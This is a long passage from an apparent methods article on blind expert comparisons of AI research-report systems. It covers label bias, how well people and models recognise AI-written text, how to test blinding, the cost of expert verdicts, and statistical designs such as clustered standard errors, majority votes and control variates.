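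After a few topics, an evaluator could probably have told which manuscripts came from the same system, even without knowing its name, and carried a preference over from one topic to the next. The protocol required evaluators not to infer identities, but they could hardly have missed a difference of nearly 100 pages. If preferences did carry over, the results for the 30 topics are not fully independent, and the confidence interval understates the uncertainty about DAS's win rate.

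### Making the documents look alike

Hwang and colleagues went further and converted all the reports to one format, to reduce bias towards any particular system's style. They suspect the conversion is partly why the experts ranked Elicit so much lower than the automatic judge did.

Elicit's wording may also have been part of the problem. In the follow-up on citations, the 15 researchers who checked single claims often found Elicit's claims confusing, even though a single claim has little layout to lose. Without those claims, the researchers' agreement with the automatic judge rose by six percentage points, both on whether a claim had full support and on whether a particular citation supported it. The conversion could also have made the claims harder to understand, for instance by separating table entries from their headings. Showing some experts the original reports would have helped to settle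 the question.

The more evaluators do to hide a document's source, the more they change what the experts judge. Removing names and file properties does no harm. Using the same font and page layout for every document does little harm to ordinary prose, but it can disadvantage a system that presents its findings in tables. Having a language model rewrite every document in the same style and at the same length would hide much more, but the experts would then also be judging the rewriting. This may have happened with OpenScholar's shortened answers, which scored higher for coverage than the full ones.

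How much to hide depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a product to buy should see the reports as the product delivers them, because layout and figures are part of the product. A developer who wants to know which system analyses the literature better may learn more from plain text in a common format.

Evaluators who need to answer both questions can give the original documents to half the judges and the converted ones to the other half. If the win rates differ, presentation matters, but the difference won't show whether judges recognised the systems or found one layout more useful.

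### How labels change verdicts

The risk from a leak depends on how much judges' verdicts change when they know the source. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured this by changing the labels on identical texts. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In each comparison, participants saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the named style. The researchers randomly assigned 556 people to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, and gave 13 AI models the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version:

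| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Among people, GPT-4's share was 13.7 percentage points higher when its text was labeled human than when it was labeled AI. Correct labels lowered its share by 7.5 points compared with no labels, which turned a small lead into an even split.

Queneau's reputation may explain part of the effect, because the human label named him. The researchers found a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on AI models.

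Labels may matter less when judges can check the work. One exercise banned the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose this version in 12 of 31 comparisons when it was correctly labelled as AI-written and in 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human-written, so the false label didn't help it, though these numbers are small. If the pattern holds for reports, knowing the source should influence experts less when they judge whether a citation supports a claim than when they judge depth or style, provided that they open the citations.

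In *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 254 people each read one story of about 200 words, which carried a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story. But people thought much more work had gone into stories labelled as human.

The results may conflict because the experiments were designed differently. Haverals and Martin's participants saw the two labels side by side and had to choose, which makes the source harder to ignore. A blind comparison of reports is more like Haverals and Martin's experiment than the story experiment. The story experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

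*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on readers with subject knowledge. Its 69 participants had a background in machine learning or related subjects, and 81% had a doctorate or equivalent. For each of three machine-learning papers, they compared the authors' original abstract, one written by a language model from the full paper, and a version of the original edited by the same model. When told which was which, participants chose the edited version 55% of the time. Without that information, no version had a significant lead.

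Labels therefore affected people who knew the subject. These readers seem to have liked the idea of a human text with AI editing. Experts who recognise the sources in a blind comparison could be biased for or against the AI text, depending on what they think of AI writing.

All three experiments compare human and AI authorship, so they don't show how much verdicts would change if a judge recognised which AI company produced each report. In that case, loyalty to a familiar product could matter more than the judge's general view of AI.

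### How well people recognise AI text

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested annotators on non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by people and half by AI. Four annotators who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, however, did little better than chance. They called 57% of the AI articles AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones. They still rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

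Five annotators who often used language models for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. A typical comparison relies on individual judges, so their individual results matter more here. Individually, they identified an average of 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones, so they were right about 91% of the time.

To identify AI-written articles, the annotators relied on formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic conclusions and words that AI models often use, such as "crucial" and "testament". Having a model paraphrase the articles did little to hide their source. But one annotator, who relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing, identified only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none when the researchers had instructed it to sound more human.

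Other studies have found that people are much worse at recognising the source. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell human writing from that of six language models. People who reported more domain expertise were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. The researchers also report that accuracy fell after a person had judged about 30 texts. The average participant judged only about two, so this finding must rest on few people.

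In the study of abstracts, about half the participants had to guess whether an abstract was human-written, AI-written or AI-edited. They were right 35 times out of 98, and random guessing would give about 33. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts for human work. All of these participants had used language models, and most claimed a good or in-depth understanding of them, so general familiarity isn't always enough to identify AI writing. But the abstracts were short, and a 50-page report offers many more clues. The model used, Llama 3.1 8B, is also small.

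Further training can also remove the usual signs of AI writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had AI models and trained writers imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that had only received instructions and examples, but 3% of those from a model with further training on each author's books.

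Software also has trouble detecting text from newer models. Pangram did about as well as the five experienced annotators on the news and magazine articles, but in *SnapJudge* (2026), a later version flagged at most a quarter of mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The 91% from 2025 may therefore not apply to reports by current systems, although people might still recognize passages that software misses, and mathematical writing may contain fewer clues than a news article.

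### Automatic judges can recognise sources too

Removing names hides even less from a language model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company behind 971 of 973 texts, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each did so for about 98%. Length hardly mattered, and both Claude models were right about all 29 texts of fewer than 500 words.

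Accuracy was lower for texts from some developers' models. Fable 5.2 attributed nearly every text by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. An automatic judge that favours writing like its own may therefore also favour some competitors' reports.

AI judges also react strongly to labels. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the labels shifted the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points. On the researchers' measure of effect size, this was 2.5 times the shift in people's choices. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers rated papers lower when a statement named an AI as the author, but not when it disclosed only AI help with the writing.

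A model that can identify a source when asked may not use that ability when it judges quality. The 13 models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with correct labels. If they had recognised GPT-4's style and rated the text lower for it, the two figures should have been closer. Those models are older than the ones that identified the companies so accurately, so the experiment is worth repeating with current judges.

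### How to test the blinding

Evaluators can find out whether judges recognised the sources by asking them. A basic test has four steps:

1. After the final verdict, ask each judge to guess who or what produced each document.
2. Ask how confident they are and what gave the source away.
3. Compare the share of correct guesses with chance.
4. Recalculate the win rates separately for judges who guessed right and judges who didn't.

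The question about the source should come last because it can change how people read. In the study of abstracts, participants who had to guess the source often commented on signs of authorship, while those who knew it commented more on evidence and usefulness. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that hiding the source makes readers look for clues to who wrote the text, but being asked to guess may have caused this instead.

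Their data show how to calculate the result. Chance is not always an equal share for each answer, because people may prefer some answers to others. These readers guessed "AI-written" only 10 times, "human-written" 45 times and "AI-edited" 43 times. With those habits, random guesses would be right about 32.5 times out of 98, so kappa between the guesses and the truth is

(35 − 32.5) / (98 − 32.5) ≈ 0.04

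The readers suspected some AI involvement in 53% of the abstracts that had it and 56% of those that didn't. Their confidence didn't indicate accuracy either. They were slightly more confident about the 33 fully AI-written abstracts than about the others, but identified only three of the 33 correctly. The source was well hidden, though the readers may have been slightly able to recognize it, since the 95% interval for the share of correct guesses runs from about 27% to 46%.

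None of the three studies in the first table reports such a test in its account of the blinding. Patwardhan and colleagues list the clues but don't say how often experts used them.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) offer a more informal check. They interviewed 21 trained writers who had judged the literary excerpts, and told the writers they had preferred some of the AI texts. Many were shocked, which suggests they hadn't recognised those texts as AI-written. Their shock doesn't show how often they recognised the AI texts they had rejected.

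### A correct guess doesn't prove bias

Judges may correctly guess a document's source from its quality. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs, each with one human and one AI report, and prefer the human report in 70. They can't identify the source from the style, so when asked to guess, they assume the better report is the human one. Their guesses will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though knowledge of the source didn't affect any verdict.

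The fourth step of the test makes the problem worse. The human report won all 70 comparisons in which the experts guessed the source correctly and lost all 30 in which they guessed wrong. This result follows entirely from how the experts made their guesses, even though it looks like extreme bias.

Comparing how often experts identify the human report with how often they prefer it can show whether they recognised it by something other than overall quality. If they identify it in 90% of pairs but prefer it in only 50%, they must have used other clues. Their explanations also help separate clues that reveal the source directly, such as "it calls itself Grok", from judgements of quality, such as "the analysis is shallow". Neither method shows how much recognising the source affected the verdicts.

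Chakrabarty and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used Pangram's scores to test whether readers mark down text they recognise as AI-written. Among trained writers, the odds of preferring an excerpt for its writing quality were about seven times lower at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom. General readers showed no such pattern. The trained writers may have recognised AI text and marked it down, or disliked its clichés as they would in anyone's work. Clichés and other measured features of style explained only 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained writers' preferences, so both explanations remain possible.

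Wrong guesses about the source can also bias a comparison, and counting only correct guesses would miss this. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), several people suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human because the writing seemed too polished, while others took typos as a sign that a human had written comments labelled as AI. An expert who thinks the same way might mark down a colleague's well-edited report because they believe AI wrote it.

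Evaluators can avoid these problems by showing correct labels to a random half of the judges and no labels to the rest. If the win rates are about the same, recognition probably matters little. They could also remove minor clues, such as em dashes and first-person phrasing, from a random half of the documents and see whether the verdicts change.

The label experiment also gives a rough estimate of the bias that arises when judges recognise the source. If correct labels would shift a win rate by d points, and a share k of the judges recognise the source on their own, the win rate shifts by about k × d. With the 7.5-point shift from the literary experiment and 60% of judges recognising the source, that is 4.5 points. That could decide a close comparison between human and AI reports, but it couldn't turn an even one into a 90% win rate. The 7.5 points come from short literary passages, so evaluators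 would need to measure the shift for long reports themselves.

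## What more reliability costs

Adding tasks, adding judges and testing the blinding all make a comparison more reliable, but they also take expert time. How much depends first on how long a single verdict takes.

### The price of one verdict

Hwang and colleagues report enough detail to work out their bill. Two annotators ranked reports on each of 200 questions, which makes 400 rankings. At 47.5 minutes each, the middle of the reported range, and $31 an hour, the cost is

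400 × 47.5/60 × $31 ≈ $9,800

A ranking cost about $25, or $8 for each of the three pairwise verdicts it implies. When the annotators also judged the separate criteria, a ranking took 90 minutes and a verdict cost $15.50. These figures exclude recruitment, training, platform fees and the researchers' time.

*GDPval* was far more expensive. Each system went through 1,980 comparisons, and an expert's first comparison on a task cost $86, or about $170,000 per system. The real bill may have been lower, because later comparisons on the same task are quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average. One hour at the same wage costs $47, which would bring the total to about $94,000. However, both estimates assume median wages, which are probably too low for such experienced people.

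The next table prices several studies at the same $31 an hour, so that differences in wages don't obscure differences in time. The time for *Deep Academic Survey* is an estimate, assuming two minutes of reading per page.

| Study | Minutes per pairwise verdict | Cost at $31 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenScholar* | 5 | $2.60 |
| *Remote Labor Index*, AI against human work | 11 | $5.90 |
| Hwang and colleagues, overall preference | 16 | $8.20 |
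| Hwang and colleagues, with criteria | 30 | $15.50 |
| *GDPval*, first comparison on a task | 109 | $56 |
| *Deep Academic Survey* | 116 | $60 |

Prices differ more than twentyfold, mostly because of how much the expert has to read and check. A low price can reflect too little checking, as in *OpenScholar*, where five minutes left experts almost no time to open a citation.

Evaluators also have to pay again whenever a new system appears. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI systems on executive decisions, warns that newer models can't feasibly be added later without repeating the whole study, because the organisation loses access to the experts who took part. A new group of experts would also produce somewhat different numbers, so evaluators can't simply add the new results to the old ones.

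### Pairs or triads

Ranking a triad of documents takes half as much reading as judging its three pairs separately, and larger groups save more. Ranking k documents takes k readings and gives a verdict on each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Judging those pairs separately would take k(k − 1) readings.

The number of readings is a good measure of cost because reading takes most of the time. This was already true in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), where crowdworkers judged web pages that each took more than 20 seconds to read. With long reports, deciding should take an even smaller share of the time. The crowdworkers were faster when they had to pick a winner than when they could declare a tie.

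The three verdicts from a triad are worth less than three separate ones, however. If three systems are equally good, document A beats both of the others in one third of all possible rankings. If its two results were independent, this would happen only a quarter of the time. The correlation between the two results is therefore

(1/3 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1/3

and together they are worth 2/(1 + 1/3), or 1.5, independent results. Three readings spent on separate pairs from different tasks would give each of the three systems one result on average. A triad thus provides about 50% more information about a system's overall win rate for the same reading, although counting verdicts suggests 100% more. For A's win rate against B alone, the gain is the full 100%, since each triad contains only one verdict on that pair.

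In simulations, larger groups seem to reduce the reading even further. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated the ranking of 1,000 texts. They compared 24 rounds of pairs with three rounds of ten-text lists, counting each list as five pairs because it contains the same number of texts. The lists required an eighth as much reading and recovered the true order equally well, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.92 for the pairs. For the same number of verdicts, those implied by a list recovered the order less well than direct comparisons, but they required so little reading that this hardly mattered.

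The simulated judges never got tired or forgot what they had read. Their mistakes depended on how close two texts were and on fixed biases about certain texts. An expert with ten 40-page reports would probably rank the first few from memory or notes. None of the expert studies described above timed the same people on pairs and on larger groups, or measured how their consistency changed, so there is no good evidence on the group size at which the extra memory load cancels the saving. Three long reports at a time is a sensible limit until somebody runs that test.

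Separate pairs do have one advantage, which is that they can expose a confused judge. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a circular triad, and a single ranking can't contain one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a measure from classical statistics based on this, the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of circular triads in one judge's verdicts, and T_max is the largest number possible. If a judge compares all ten pairs among five documents and the documents win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, two of the ten triads are circular. The maximum for five documents is five, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, which is hardly better than the 0.5 that guessing gives on average. With only three documents, a judge who guesses produces no circular triad 75% of the time, so evaluators need many sets before the check is informative.

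Consistency also differs from repeatability. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models decide who should get housing help or emergency care first. Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Having human judges repeat a few old comparisons after a break would measure their repeatability, whether they compare documents in pairs or triads.

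### More tasks or more judges

Evaluators can spend their money on new tasks or on further verdicts about the same ones. Verdicts on the same task are not independent. If the professional's deliverable was unusually good, all nine verdicts on it will tend to go the same way. With n tasks and m verdicts on each, the standard error of a win rate p is

√(p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)r] / (nm))

where r is the correlation between two verdicts on the same task.

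For 220 tasks with nine verdicts each and a win rate near 50%, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points if all the verdicts were independent. If r is 0.4, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the 1,980 verdicts give only as much precision as about 470 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.4 between verdicts on the same task is plausible for *GDPval*, though probably a little high. When each side wins about half the time, the correlation between two judges is twice their agreement rate minus one, so 71% agreement means about 0.42. But that figure is for two experts judging the same deliverable. Each task has nine verdicts, and each verdict shares its deliverable with only two of the others. The other six are on different attempts by the same system. If the correlation with those six is 0.2, the average correlation is 0.25 and the standard error is 1.9 points.

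*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for groups of unequal size and applies it to automatic tests. One test has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the groups gave 1.62, which corresponds to an r of about 0.28. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

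The next table shows what different designs would buy at $86 per verdict, with r at 0.4:

| Tasks | Verdicts per task | Standard error, in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 3.4 | $19,000 |
| 220 | 3 | 2.6 | $57,000 |
| 220 | 9 | 2.3 | $170,000 |
| 660 | 1 | 1.9 | $57,000 |
| 1,320 | 1 | 1.4 | $114,000 |

Even an unlimited number of verdicts on the 220 tasks would leave an error of 2.1 points. The last row is feasible because the full *GDPval* set contains 1,320 tasks. One verdict on each of them would have given a much more precise win rate than nine on each of the 220, and would have cost less, at least at first-time prices.

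More verdicts per task make sense when new tasks are expensive. If a new task costs T and a verdict costs V, the best number of verdicts per task is roughly

√(T/V × (1 − r)/r)

A professional's deliverable in *GDPval* cost $361. Charging all of that to one AI system makes T/V 4.2, and the formula then gives 2.5 verdicts per task. But the study uses the same deliverable for every system, so with seven systems it costs $52 each, and the best number of verdicts per task falls to one. Checking the tasks adds to T, so the true number is somewhat higher. When evaluators compare only AI systems and already have a set of questions, T is close to zero and one verdict per task is best.

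Several studies of other kinds of labelling reached the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used labels of emotion in conversations, found that spreading a budget over more items beat concentrating it in all 15 settings tested. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowdworkers to help check explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, found that one or two raters per item gave the smallest error at most budgets. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes an evaluation of AI answers with citations. Its organisers also chose to judge more topics less thoroughly, checking only the first source cited for each sentence.

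*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), by contrast, found that for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. The findings probably differ because the measurements have different purposes. Some measures score a model by how closely it matches people's responses to each item, and one response is a poor guide to what people in general think. A win rate is an average over tasks, so one verdict per task is enough to estimate it.

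The formula also does not account for the same few people judging many tasks. If experts' personal win rates for a system have a standard deviation of five points, a panel of five adds 5/√5, or 2.2 points, of error that more tasks cannot remove, while a panel of 20 adds 1.1. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the budget needed for a significant result. In one dataset, it also raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. For expert comparisons, the cheapest way to reduce this error is to divide the same number of verdicts among more people, although each new person needs training.

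Calculating the difference between two AI systems task by task, as Miller recommends, also makes the estimate more precise at no extra cost. When both systems are compared with the same professional on the same tasks, they tend to do badly on the same hard ones, and this shared variation cancels out of the difference. If each win rate has a standard error of 2.3 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 if the two results are treated as unrelated.

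### What a majority vote buys

A second and third judge are more useful when the goal is the right verdict on a particular document. How much they help depends on how accurate each judge is. If every comparison has one right answer and judges make mistakes independently, two judges who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time.

The majority of three such experts is right with probability

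a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 92%

| Experts | Majority is right | Cost at $86 per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | $86 |
| 3 | 92% | $258 |
| 5 | 96% | $430 |
| 7 | 98% | $602 |

The second and third experts together add nine or ten points, and the next two add only four. Evaluators can always get the same result as a majority of three for less money by asking the third expert only when the first two disagree. That happens 29% of the time, so the average comparison needs 2.29 verdicts instead of 3.

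Experts' mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, and majority votes also reduce this bias. If system X wrote the better report on 70% of tasks and each expert is right 82% of the time, X will win about 63% of single verdicts. Adding tasks would only make the estimate of that 63% more precise. Taking the majority vote of three experts would raise it to 67%. Evaluators who trust the two assumptions could instead correct for the mistakes with arithmetic, at no cost.

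Experts often disagree because they want different things from a report, and then neither assumption holds. If 60% of specialists prefer X's reports on every task and 40% prefer Y's, X's correct win rate is 60%. Majority votes of three judges would raise it to 65%, votes of nine to 73%, and votes of very large panels to nearly 100%. The minority's preference disappears from the result, though two in five readers may share it. Adding judges also doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share.

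For a win rate, it is therefore safer to count every expert's verdict separately and use the clustered formula for the error. Majority votes suit questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a report contains a serious legal mistake.

### Combining expert and automatic verdicts

Automatic verdicts are cheap, but a win rate based on them alone includes all of the judge's biases. Control variates, an old statistical technique, can use the cheap verdicts without importing the bias. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply it to win rates as follows:

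1. Run the automatic judge on all the comparisons.
2. Choose some of the comparisons at random and have experts judge them.
3. Calculate the experts' win rate on this sample.
4. Calculate the automatic judge's win rate on the sample and on all the comparisons.
5. Multiply the difference between the two automatic win rates by a weight, and subtract the result from the experts' win rate.

The weight is the covariance between the two kinds of verdict divided by the variance of the automatic ones. As an example, experts judge 100 of 1,000 comparisons and prefer X in 58% of them. The automatic judge prefers X in 66% of the same 100 but in only 60% of all 1,000, so the sample seems to have been unusually favourable to X. With a weight of 0.4, the corrected win rate is

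58% − 0.4 × (66% − 60%) = 55.6%

The automatic judge picks X more often than the experts do, but this bias affects both of its win rates and cancels out if the sample is random. If experts choose the comparisons that interest them, the correction can be wrong.

The saving depends on c, the correlation between the automatic judge's verdicts and an expert's on individual comparisons. At best, the variance falls to 1 − c² of what it was, so evaluators can reach the same precision with a share c² fewer expert verdicts. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. If both sides win equally often, agreement rates translate into savings like this:

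| Agreement with a person | c | Largest saving in expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (*GDPval*'s automatic judge) | 0.31 | 10% |
| 68% (GPT-5.2 on Chatbot Arena) | 0.37 | 13% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% |

Actual savings have been similar to those in the upper rows. Zhou and colleagues saved up to 12.2% of human verdicts with ready-made judges and up to 24.8% after training a judge on earlier human verdicts. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports savings of 7% to 13% with older measures such as ROUGE. Those measures ranked question-answering systems fairly well on average, but for one system their correlation with human judgments of single answers was only 0.31.

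Evaluators should calculate c separately for each pair of systems. A judge that always picks the stronger system may agree with experts 85% of the time, but its verdict for that pair never varies. It therefore can't show whether a sample was unusually favourable, and it saves nothing.

Noise in the experts' verdicts also limits the saving. Chaganty and colleagues prove that even an automatic measure that perfectly predicted average human opinion would not remove this noise. For win rates, c² can't exceed the correlation between two experts' verdicts. If two experts agree 71% of the time, that correlation is about 0.42, so a perfect automatic judge would reduce the number of verdicts needed by at most 42%. Clearer questions can raise that limit. When Chaganty and colleagues asked crowdworkers to correct a summary instead of rating it, the noise fell by about two thirds relative to the real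 differences between summaries. However, each correction cost $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

Prediction-powered inference extends the same idea from averages to other results, including Bradley–Terry strengths. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapt it to websites that choose each new pair of models based on earlier votes. Their method gives more weight to votes on pairs that the website rarely shows, so that popular pairs don't dominate the ranking. It also relies less on the automatic judge where the judge predicts human votes badly. In simulations, the method cut costs by up to 53%. In large samples, its result is at least as precise as one from human votes alone, but this may not hold for a study with 50 expert verdicts, which are too few to estimate the weights well. Sargent and colleagues also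 prove that some random sampling of human votes has to continue unless the automatic judge is perfect.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule for the share of comparisons that should go to experts. If expert verdicts become four times as expensive relative to automatic ones, that share should only halve. In the paper's experiment, a strong language model stood in for the experts, at about 16 times the price of a weaker one. Under the rule, the stronger model should have judged about 17% of the items, but the researchers had used it for 5%.

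### A budget for a small study

A company has $6,000 to find out which of three systems writes the best research reports. It pays specialists $60 an hour, and ranking three reports takes 50 minutes. Producing a report and having an automatic judge read it costs $2. These prices are assumptions, but they are in line with the cheaper studies above. One reasonable plan is:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
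|---|---|---|
| An hour of training for six specialists | 6 × $60 | $360 |
| One ranking on each of 80 tasks | 80 × $50 | $4,000 |
| A second ranking on 20 of the tasks | 20 × $50 | $1,000 |
| Reports and automatic verdicts | 240 × $2 | $480 |
| 25 minutes each to guess the sources, after the last ranking | 6 × $25 | $150 |
| Total | | $5,990 |

The $5,000 for rankings could also pay for other designs. With r at 0.4, the standard error of one system's win rate against another would be:

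| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, ranked once | 5.0 |
| 80 tasks, 20 of them ranked twice | 5.4 |
| 50 tasks, ranked twice | 5.9 |
| 150 separate pairs, each on a different task | 7.1 |
| 20 tasks, ranked five times | 8.1 |

The second design is slightly less precise, but it lets the company estimate how often the specialists agree, which it couldn't do without repeated rankings. That estimate will be rough, with a margin of error of at least 12 points either way.

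A standard error of 5.4 points gives a confidence interval of about 11 points in each direction. The study has roughly a three-in-four chance of showing a significant lead if one system's true win rate against another is 65%, but only about a two-in-five chance if it is 60%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many rankings, which would cost about $20,000.

The company might instead extend the study with automatic verdicts. Producing and judging reports on another 320 tasks would cost $1,920. If the automatic judge agrees with a specialist 70% of the time, this would reduce the variance by about 13%. The same money would pay for reports and expert rankings on 34 new tasks, which would reduce the variance by about 30%. Automatic verdicts reduce the variance more for the same money only if the judge agrees with specialists more than about 80% of the time. The company can measure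 this agreement on the first 80 tasks before it spends the money, although with so few tasks the measurement could be off by about nine percentage points.
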